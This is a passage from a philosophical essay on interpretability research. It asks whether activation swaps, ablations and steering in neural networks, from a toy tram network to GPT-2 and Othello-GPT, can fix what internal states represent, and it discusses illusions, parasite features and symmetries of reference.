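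Even the number of variables an edit changes can depend on how we describe the network's state. Suppose we describe the tram network's state with two binary variables, one for which half of the ring the tram is in and one for the stop within that half. States 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11. Changing the state from 2 to 3 then changes one variable, while changing it from 1 to 2 changes both, even though the experimenter overwrote one register with one number each time.

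Jørgensen and colleagues use much the same case. They take a variable with four equally likely values and recode it as two bits. Setting the original variable to its first value makes both bits 0. On the single-node interpretation, this counts as setting the second bit to 0, so the two-bit model predicts that the first bit will be 0 half the time, but it is always 0. The two-bit model still meets a standard definition of causal abstraction, so that definition doesn't guarantee that we can change the abstract variables one at a time.

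The cholesterol problem can also arise inside a network. Suppose researchers identify a variable with the sum of two activations, but the next layer computes twice the first activation minus the second. Adding 1 to the sum changes the next layer's result by 2 if the experimenter adds it all to the first activation, by −1 if they add it all to the second, and by 1/2 if they split it equally. The instruction "add 1 to the variable" doesn't specify which of these edits to make.

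Something similar applies to changes made by training. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two ways developers might try to make a language model more honest: rewarding answers that people rate highly, and constitutional AI, which trains a model with the help of written principles. They argue that we have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on honesty. A causal theory of the model's behaviour would have to specify, for example, which of the model's other attributes are allowed to change.

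When an edit has an unexpected result, researchers can conclude, as Sofia did, that their hypothesis about the variable was wrong or that the edit also disturbed something else. The second explanation is often reasonable, because a single vector can combine several unrelated directions. But if they accept it whenever a prediction fails, no result can count against the hypothesis. Jørgensen and colleagues write in their conclusion that we can't tell from a failed prediction alone whether the fault lies in the model or the interpretation.

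The remedy is to decide which edits count as setting a variable before seeing what they do. Interchange interventions with a fixed alignment map do this, since the map specifies which part of the activation to replace regardless of the output. They do it less well if researchers choose the map because it gives the right outputs and then test it on the same inputs. The extreme case is the proof that any algorithm fits any network, where we picked the activation that would count as setting the variable by checking that it led to the output we wanted, which is essentially what Sofia did. Testing the map on new inputs matters because the map can still turn out to be wrong on them.

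### Global and local doubts

So far we have asked which variable an edit changed. Even if we know that the experimenter changed the right variable and nothing else, we can still have two quite different doubts about whether the network now represents the tram as being at Market.

A global doubt about reference applies to the experimenter's own words too. If any consistent theory is true under countless assignments of referents, then every word in the experimenter's notebook can be reinterpreted, including "register", "3" and "Market". Under a local doubt, we accept that the experimenter's words refer to what we ordinarily think they refer to. "Market" then names a definite place, and the only question is what makes state 3 stand for it.

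The same distinction applies to Lewis's detective and the global descriptivist. The detective names Jack the Ripper in a language that already refers, while the global descriptivist has to explain the reference of the whole vocabulary at once. Lewis calls the detective's method "disappointingly modest" because it only provides more reference to people who already have some.

The doubt raised by Putnam's shuffled referents applies equally to "the thermometer reads 20" and "the drug lowered her blood pressure", so it gives us no special reason to distrust claims about neural networks. A critic who accepts the report about the register but uses this doubt to reject the report about Market is applying it selectively. The critic may be right about Market but needs another argument, for instance that nothing connects the register to that stop.

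Defenders of interventions can make the opposite mistake of dismissing a local doubt on the grounds that the same reasoning would show that nobody's words refer to anything. It wouldn't show that, because people ride trams, look at the signs and correct one another about the names of stops. The local doubter can accept that this is enough for the word "Market" to refer, and still point out that our hypothetical register has never had anything to do with a tram.

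The two doubts have different consequences for the claim that interventions constrain content. A global doubt affects intervention results as much as any other scientific finding. If Lewis's reply to Putnam removes that doubt, the experimenter can use the words "register" and "Market" with confidence. But this doesn't settle what the network's register refers to, because whatever connects the experimenter's word "Market" to the stop may have no counterpart in the register.

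How much interventions can do against a local doubt depends on how much the doubter grants. Geiger and colleagues answer a narrow version, in which the doubter grants the contents of the network's inputs and outputs, and edits can help to show which state goes with which stop. In a broader version, the doubter grants that the experimenter's words refer but grants none of the network's symbols, so all 24 pairings of states with stops remain available. Being sure that the experimenter's words refer helps little here, because each pairing is a definite claim in the experimenter's language.

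In a sense, the experimenter could simply declare that state 3 refers to Market, as the detective does with "Jack the Ripper". People read gauges that way, and for the experimenter the register would then be a sign for the tram's position. But the experimenter could also declare that state 3 refers to winter, and the network would behave as before. Devitt argues that reference is supposed to help explain behaviour. This kind of reference explains why the experimenter goes to Market to catch the tram, but it doesn't explain anything the network does.

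### The reply that an edit is an event

A more direct answer to Putnam is that the just-more-theory reply works on statements added to a theory, and an edit is an event, not a statement. Overwriting a register changes the voltages in a chip, and a different letter comes out, whether or not anyone describes what happened.

This is correct as far as it goes. It applies Lewis's distinction between stating a constraint and meeting it, and it relies, as he does, on the view that "Referring isn't just something we do." Lewis also thinks that even if Putnam's argument worked, the world would still contain things with parts, and classes and relations among them. The only trouble would be that too many interpretations counted as intended, so on any view the edit really happened.

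The local doubter does not deny that the edit happened, but asks what it has to do with Market. The edit involved only an experimenter, a chip and some letters, and it would have happened just the same if the experimenter had thought of the states as seasons. An event can favour one referent over another only if it bears on some condition on reference.

A causal condition is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to apply to edits. On a crude version, a state refers to whatever causes it. The experimenter caused state 3 on this occasion, but nobody thinks state 3 therefore refers to the experimenter. A sensible causal theory would have to set the edit aside and look at what normally puts the network into state 3. Because an edit overrides those normal causes, it can show the effects of state 3 but not what usually produces it.

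In Jørgensen and colleagues' terms, the event is an action, and an action doesn't come labelled as a particular intervention. To get from the event to the report about the position variable, we have to interpret the action, and to get to the report about Market, we also have to pair states with stops. The reply that an edit is an event provides neither the interpretation nor the pairing. If the register were connected to a sensor on the tram, and someone moved the tram to Market and watched the register change to 3, that would also be an event, but it would include the tram and the stop.

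## Experiments that swap activations between inputs

Fixing an alignment map in advance stops researchers from explaining away every failed swap, as Sofia did, but they first have to find a map. Distributed alignment search is a widely used method for finding one. It often gives excellent scores, but critics have shown that a network can score well on a variable it doesn't use.

### From groups of neurons to learned directions

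In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* set out a three-stage procedure. Researchers write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, propose a place in the network for each of the algorithm's variables, and use interchange interventions to test whether each place behaves as its variable should. The main test used sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which the network had to label as entailment, contradiction or neither. A version of BERT, an early transformer language model, labelled 88% of new pairs correctly, and swapping activations showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that determines the labels. A network with an older design labelled only 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

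The paper contrasts this procedure with probing, arguing that with swaps "information content is established through purely causal properties". The experiments below give some reason to doubt that claim.

The 2021 procedure had two practical limits. Researchers had to try the possible places one by one, and each variable had to have its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second limit with a network of two neurons. The network receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons compute 0.94x − 0.34y and 0.34x + 0.94y, and it outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8, which always gives the right answer.

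Suppose we guess that the first neuron holds x and the second holds y. We run the network on 0, 1 and replace the first neuron's value with the one it has on 1, 1. The algorithm now has two 1s, so it predicts "true". But the neurons' values add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The guess fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes x and y in both neurons. If we rotate the activation back, swap the first coordinate and rotate it forward again, we get exactly the activation for 1, 1, and the network outputs "true".

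Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates to give each variable.
2. They pick a base input and a source input, copy the variable's value from the source run of the algorithm into the base run, and record what the algorithm then outputs.
3. They make the matching swap in the network by rotating both activations, copying the variable's coordinates, rotating back and letting the network finish.
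4. They adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights never change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of items were alike. For the algorithm that checks each pair separately, the best rotation reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. An algorithm whose one variable recorded the first item scored barely above chance, and the record of whether the first pair matched contained no separate record of the first item. These results suggest that the network had computed whether the items matched.

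Geiger and colleagues got another perfect score with a version of BERT that compared sentences differing in one word. The variable recorded whether the first sentence's word entails the second's, as "taxi" entails "car". But when they searched within the coordinates they had found, these split almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second. The swap had worked because copying both words also copies whether the first entails the second. The two scores of 100% therefore had different explanations, and it took a further experiment to show this. Both scores also come from the input pairs used in the search, so they are weaker evidence than scores on new pairs.

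As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which got the equality task right only half the time. The search achieved nothing in small networks, and they concluded that it cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so searching for a rotation can have some success even on an untrained network if there are enough directions to choose from.

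### Swapping along an idle direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network in which a swap succeeds through a pathway that the network never uses. The network copies a number x to its output through three neurons. The first and third neurons hold x, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", though changing it would change the output.

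On the input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and on the input 5 it is (5, 0, 5). If we copy the third neuron from the second run into the first, the output becomes 5, as expected. Now suppose we instead swap along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs, and the swap adds half of that to each of the two neurons. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third neuron, which normally carries x to the output, has not changed. The swap produced this output by using the difference in the first neuron to change the second, which affects the output.

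Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing the name that a sentence mentions only once. Earlier work had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 add a signal about the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, a running total that every component reads from and adds to. Components in later layers use this signal to choose a name. The layer-8 multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 neurons between these two groups of components, seemed to contribute very little. But distributed alignment search found a direction in the MLP that appeared to carry the signal.

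The table compares this direction with one that the search found in the residual stream. The middle column shows how far the swap reduced the model's preference for its original answer. Above 100%, the model preferred the other name on average, which is the intended result. The "unread part" is the part of the direction that later computations do not use. For the residual stream, it is the part that the main name-choosing components do not use.

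| What they swapped | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the rest of the network does not use, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part was removed. Makelov and colleagues tested both directions on names and sentence templates that they had not used in the search, so testing a map on new inputs does not rule out an effect that depends on an unused part of the activations.

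Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, arguing that the test can reject a good direction. (Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper they criticise.) In the three-neuron network, raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third neuron overlaps with a direction that does not affect the output. If we remove this overlap and repeat the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore count the third neuron as an illusion too, although it alone carries the input to the output. Wu and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect the directions in which activations vary to be orthogonal to those that have no effect on later layers.

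Their calculation, though, depends on the length of the vector they swap along. Removing the overlap shortens the vector, and they don't restore its length. If we do restore it, as they report that Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is the full 5. They say in a footnote that this would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Restoring the length still doesn't make the test work, because the supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 as well. Without the rescaling, that direction gives 2.6 and so looks better than the real one. Either way, the test is no use in a network this small, where only one direction affects the output.

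Wu and colleagues also dispute the results for GPT-2. The model gets about 92% of these sentences right, so they see a swap that changes 4.2% of its answers as a failure to find anything. They add that the measure of preference can mislead. If the probability of a name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead halves but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

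The two groups disagree more about how to describe the network than about the network itself. In their own search, Wu and colleagues also found a strong signal in the residual stream and almost none in the MLP. They would regard a well-supported case of the effect as an interesting discovery about hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they call some explanations illusory without having a definition of the true one. They also concede that the distinction is artificial in their three-neuron network, because rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the natural one. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix components that do different jobs.

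The MLP may contain two records of the signal whose effects normally cancel, and the swap may have separated them. But Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That seems the best reason to distrust the result, because finding a direction tells us little about what the network has learned if the direction is available whatever the weights are.

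### Edited states that no input produces

No input to the three-neuron network can produce the activation (3, 2, 1), because the second neuron is always 0. Each value that a swap transplants occurs on some input, but there may be no input that produces it together with the rest of the activation.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple proof that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce a point outside almost any other shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The tram network doesn't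 have this problem because its whole state is one number, so every swap puts it in a state that ordinary strings also produce.

Grant and colleagues examined three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search applied to a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that all three produced unnatural activations. They stress that this does not make the earlier conclusions wrong. If an edited activation differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore, the difference usually does not undermine claims about those layers as a whole.

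An intervention can mislead when it produces activations that natural inputs never produce. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three neurons, and answers A if any of them is active. The third neuron is never active on natural inputs. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes. For one of the B inputs, the network then answers A, but only because the third neuron has become active. The result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, even though no natural A activates that neuron.

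They then extend the network to show that an edit's effects can stay hidden. In most contexts, the network still classifies the edited input as A. But when another part of the activation is high enough, the network classifies the input as a third class, C, which it would not do in the same context without the edit. An experimenter could find this only by testing the edit in the right context, and nobody can test every context.

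One remedy is to penalise unnatural edits during the search. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average the natural activations whose variable values match those intended for the edited activation, and they pull the edited activation towards that average. On simulated data, this reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the swaps less accurate. The resulting maps also worked better on groups of classes not used in the search. But they warn that less divergence does not guarantee that an edit has avoided every hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

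### Parasite features

A swap can also mislead when the edited state is ordinary. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues first imagine a language model that handles English grammar well and has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add one neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. Nothing reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as it did before.

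To see how a swap can join the two, suppose the relevant part of the activation can be written as two numbers. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one when this second number is above 0. So "the man" gives (−1, −1), and "the woman" gives (1, −1).

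When researchers swap a single coordinate using a linear map, the edited activation always has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

Here the map reads the difference between the two activations along direction r and writes the change along direction w. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Other reversible linear maps can use two different directions, provided that r · w = 1.

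We now swap from "the woman" into "the man". With a rotation, the best choice is the direction halfway between gender and number, which gives (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. A more general map can read along r = (1, 0), which is gender alone, and write along w = (1, 1). The difference in gender is 2, so the edited activation is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

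The subject's gender does not affect the number of the verb in this model, even though we appear to have found a variable through which it does. Comparing the edited activation with natural ones would not reveal the mistake, because (1, 1) is the model's usual activation for "the women", though sentences about one man or one woman do not produce it.

Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two kinds of input, with an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. The illusions described by Makelov and colleagues are a special case in which the rest of the network doesn't use the discriminative direction and the steering direction is normally inactive. In general, the network may use both directions for other purposes.

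Their theorem about linear maps says when this is possible. Some direction must separate the two kinds of input, with values above d for one kind and below −d for the other. Another direction must control the output, so that values above s give one result and values below −s give the other. The two directions must not coincide, and the activations must satisfy

gap / spread > (M + s) / 2d.

M is the largest magnitude of any natural activation along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between a natural activation and either of the thresholds at s and −s. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same kind. The map has to amplify the difference between the two kinds of input, which is at least 2d, enough to reach M + s and change the output. It must also keep the amplified spread smaller than the gap, or swaps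 between inputs of the same kind would change the output too. These conditions can hold even if the network does not connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Real models already contain many directions that separate inputs, so they don't need an extra neuron. Sutter and colleagues searched for parasite features using a rotation followed by a reversible linear change to two of the rotated coordinates. This map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone, but it can read and write along different directions.

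Their first task used pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model that handles ordinary gender and number agreement well. They invented a false rule that "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The search found maps for this rule that had strong effects on new sentences, most of all in the fourth layer. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently.

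To see what the map had found, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sentences about men and sentences about women formed separate groups along one diagonal. The model's preference for singular or plural verbs changed along the other diagonal, so the direction that separated the two groups did not control the verb.

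They repeated the analysis for genuine number agreement, where "key" should lead to "is" and "keys" to "are". Here, the singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and the plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the outputs. The contrast suggests that the crossed pattern in the false task was not just a product of how they drew the plot.

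A parasite is more worrying in the second task, because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm, while nobody believes the rule in the first. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens column. A well-known benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that Llama3.1-8b, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, has a variable for whether to carry. If it does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which involves no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

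Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found it, with the best results in layer 20. The plot showed the same crossed pattern as the gender task. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and the answer went up or down by 10 along the other.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the model finish its sums. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces in ten trials gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, and those results varied by only about 0.13 percentage points, so the loss was slightly larger than random removals tended to cause. We would expect a much bigger loss if the model relied on this subspace to carry. However, the researchers caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove that the model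 never used the subspace. They could not run this check on the gender task because the model does not follow the false rule.

Another result seems more damaging to the case for a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues searched for maps that would make the swap change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. For every number, they found a map that worked at least 96.6% of the time. A carry in ordinary addition is always worth 10, so if the method can make it worth 7, its success in making it worth 10 is poor evidence that the model itself uses a carry worth 10. The model might still have a carry variable that these maps cannot isolate, and Sutter and colleagues leave open that it has one in a non-linear form.

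They found another parasite in a task about reviews. Swapping activations from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert was supposed to make the model describe the sentiment as negative. On average, these swaps made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other one, even though a review's topic, food or entertainment, has nothing to do with whether it is favourable.

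### What triggers a state and what the state does

Calling a feature parasitic assumes that its two directions are unrelated, but Sutter and colleagues do not define "unrelated" precisely. They offer two conditions, either of which should usually be enough: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect the outcome that the other controls. We can apply the first condition to gender and verb number only because we already know what "man", "woman", "is" and "are" mean. It helps less with carrying, which is related to adding 10, so the evidence that its feature is parasitic comes from the plot, the ablation and the maps for other numbers.

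This matters because, on most accounts of representation, including Harding's, a state's content depends on both what triggers it and what it does. In the frog's tectum, the same activity responds to moving spots and drives the snap. With a parasite feature, the direction that carries the information differs from the one that has the effect, and the experimenter's map joins them. A researcher who looked only at whether the swaps succeeded could wrongly conclude that pythia-1b uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

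So a successful swap shows that a change read from one place and written to another would have the predicted effect, but not that the network itself links what triggers a state to what the state does. To establish that link, researchers need to know that natural changes in the input move the activation in the direction that has the effect, as they did for genuine number agreement. The claim that swaps establish content through purely causal properties therefore needs more support, because a state's causal properties include its normal causes, which the experimenter replaces in a swap.

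### A faithful link and its referents

The evidence for a faithful link is fairly good for number agreement. In pythia-1b, "key" leads to a state that makes "is" more likely, and "keys" to one that makes "are" more likely. We call the first state "singular" because we know that "key" stands for one key. If "key" stood for several keys and "keys" for one, and we exchanged the meanings of "is" and "are" to match, every activation swap would have the same result, but we would have to call the first state "plural". So even a faithful link doesn't rule out the permutation of referents.

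The same limit appears without any such exchange in the small network that judges whether two pairs are alike. Its inputs were lists of random numbers, which the researchers treated as objects without saying what objects they were. The swaps support the claim that the network computes whether two lists match, but, as with B₂, they don't settle what kind of thing is matching.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know what a network's inputs and outputs mean before swapping any activations. They describe this knowledge as "a consequence of how a neural network is used and trained". In their network for "true" and "false", for example, researchers know from the start that an input of 1 stands for "true", but they have to discover what the intermediate states correspond to.

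## Experiments that remove or steer internal states

Ablation and steering are cruder than swaps, and they support different conclusions. If a network can no longer do a task after researchers remove a component, it needed that component. If adding a vector produces some behaviour, the change was sufficient for that behaviour. Neuroscientists use the same two tests to decide whether a pattern of brain activity carries a memory. Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* lists them among the usual criteria. Impairing the pattern should weaken the behaviour that shows the animal remembers, and recreating the pattern should produce that behaviour.

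A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the tram network kept a spare copy of its state and read the copy whenever the main register was blank. Blanking the main register would not change the printed letter, but overwriting it with a 3 would. An edit can also be too coarse. If the experimenter wiped a part of the chip that held both the register and the table of letters, the network would fail, but we wouldn't know which of the two it had needed.

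Mace thinks coarse edits are a serious problem in brain research. Interventions there change several things at once, so a memory could still be stored in molecules, synapses or groups of neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can change a single number, but even that may disturb several properties. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines researchers who blur BERT's record of whether the nouns in a sentence are singular or plural. As they predicted, BERT then can't choose between "wave" and "waves". But the edit has also scrambled BERT's record of the sentence's grammatical structure, which may be why it fails.

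### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue lists of moves such as "C5, C4". The network had 60 input symbols, one for each square that starts empty, and never received the rules or any picture of the board.

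After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its first choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained a network without any of the games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of the tree of possible games.

A probe could recover the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output differed in one square. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that no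 legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

That probe was a small neural network, because linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers when they instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. They could also edit the board more simply, by adding one vector at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for no edit, and erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 2.73.

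There are 192 of these vectors, one for each possible content of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the vectors can be built from a code for squares, a code for colours and a rule for combining the two. Edits based on this description and edits with the separate vectors both brought the errors close to zero in 1,000 positions, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried ten strengths for each edit in every position. If they kept the best one each time, the errors are lower than they would have been with a strength chosen in advance.

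### When the network repairs an edit

Othello-GPT can undo an edit to its activations. In one example, Li and colleagues edited the fifth layer's activations to flip the disc at C4, but one layer later the probe decoded the disc's original colour again. The later layer could still draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. When Li and colleagues repeated the edit in the following layers, the network stopped restoring the disc. Their best results came from editing five layers in succession.

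Someone who had edited only the fifth layer might have concluded from the output that the record of the board there had no effect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the record to notes on scratch paper that several layers add to while others are already reading them, so controlling it may require editing more than one layer. But an edit to five layers shows only that changing all five is sufficient, and leaves open what any one of them contributes.

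Compensation is a bigger problem for ablation. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond when a particular pattern of three squares makes a move legal, such as a diagonal ending at H3. They set these neurons to zero and measured how much probability the network still gave to the move. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different pattern made the move legal.

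For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the control pattern. So the neurons contribute to recognising their pattern. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms they have not found. The experiment can't show whether these mechanisms always help recognise the pattern or only make up for the missing neurons. The control result suggests that the edit was somewhat coarse, since it sometimes suppressed moves that depended on another pattern.

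Nanda and colleagues found a sign of such redundancy in late positions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and this happened more often as the game went on. Editing the network's record of the board in 1,000 late positions still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average. The record could therefore still control the moves, even if the network could often have computed them without it.

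An ablation can also look harmless because researchers average its effect over the wrong inputs. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games. One pair was standard Othello and NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games, and a small group of components identifies which game is being played. When the researchers removed this group, the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The components matter in the few positions where the two games allow different moves, and those positions hardly affect the average.

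The researchers also steered the same components on sequences that fitted both games. Among moves legal in exactly one game, steering in one direction raised the share of probability on standard Othello moves from 48% to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a comparable component outside the group had no effect. Ablation and steering experiments that agree are more convincing than either alone, because a backup mechanism can hide a component's role from the ablation but does not produce an effect when researchers steer the component.

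### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can work without being the one the network itself uses. Suppose the next layer depends only on the sum 2a + b, where a and b are two activations. Adding 1 to a raises the sum by 2. So does adding 2 to b, or making any other change (x, y) for which 2x + y = 2. These vectors point in different directions but have the same effect on the output.

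Chawla and colleagues found something similar in a network trained on standard Othello and DelFlank, a game in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The vectors for the same square in the two games had an average similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the standard vectors edited DelFlank boards nearly as well as DelFlank's own vectors did. Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses one record of the board for both games. That seems plausible, but the result also means that we can't infer the record's exact direction from a successful edit. The direction that has an effect may not be the one that carries the information, as parasite features show.

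This is uncertainty about the vehicle, and it need not affect the content. Two vectors might both make the network treat a disc as the current player's. It matters more when researchers want to show that a network keeps a particular quantity in a particular place. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) describes a test for networks that process languages in which one has to keep count, for instance of open brackets. It finds a direction w from a probe and removes some or all of the activation along it:

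h_new = h − α(w · h)w.

Here w has length 1, and α runs from 0, which removes nothing, to 1, which removes everything along w. For comparison, the test also removes random directions. The edited activation goes straight to the final step, which turns it into a prediction, so no later layer can compensate for the edit. The test therefore shows only what the final step uses, not whether the network's earlier computations depend on the count.

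Changing an internal state by degrees is a stricter test than removing it, because an arbitrary direction that happened to flip the output would be unlikely to give the right prediction at each of many intermediate values. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies networks that predict the behaviour of interacting agents. Their activations contain a "belief state" for each agent, a set of probabilities for things the sequence doesn't directly reveal. When the researchers inserted the belief state from another sequence, the network predicted the next symbol of that sequence almost as well as an unedited network predicts its own. They also mixed the two belief states in various proportions, and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs in general rather than just memorising particular cases.

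### Contents that predict different moves

Steering can help settle what a state represents when the proposed contents predict different behaviour, as "mine" and "black" do. Suppose Black opens at C5, which flips the disc at D5. Black now has C5, D4, D5 and E5, White has only E4, and White can play C4, C6 or E6. We add the vector for D4 that Nanda and colleagues label "mine".

If the vector stands for "belongs to the player about to move", the network should now treat D4 as White's, which would make the legal moves B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. If it stands for "black", nothing should change, because D4 is already black. Both interpretations predict the same moves on Black's turns, so editing only those positions could not distinguish them. Nanda and colleagues' low error rates are strong evidence that the vector stands for "mine", provided that their test positions included White's turns.

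The results for unreachable boards count against the view that the activations only record which group of game histories the current one belongs to, where histories that lead to the same board form one group. No history leads to an unreachable board, so on this view the edited state would stand for no group, and there would be no reason to expect any particular moves. Yet the network predicted the moves that would be legal on that board. The activations could still represent histories in another way, since the network might record a separate fact about the history for each square and combine these facts in new ways.

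### Four ways to lay out the board

No edit can decide between contents that always predict the same moves. Othello has some, because the board is symmetrical. In Li and colleagues' notation, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, the game starts with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. A square has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Four of them put black discs where black discs were and white discs where white discs were:

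| Rearrangement of the board | C5 goes to | D4 goes to | A1 goes to | A8 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C5 | D4 | A1 | A8 |
| Half turn | F4 | E5 | H8 | H1 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 | E3 | D4 | A1 | H1 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A8 to H1 | D6 | E5 | H8 | A8 |

The four squares in the C5 column are Black's four possible opening moves. The rules depend only on lines, neighbouring squares and flipped discs, and the rearrangements preserve all of these. So if we use the half turn to reinterpret every symbol, with "C5" standing for F4 and so on, every legal game remains legal.

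Editing the network's activations doesn't fix what they refer to. Under the half turn, the vector we took to represent D4 represents E5. After the edit, the network's five moves stand for G3, F3, E3, D3 and C3, which are exactly the legal moves on the turned board. Every other edit to the board also fits the half turn, just as every edit to the tram network fitted all the rotations of its ring.

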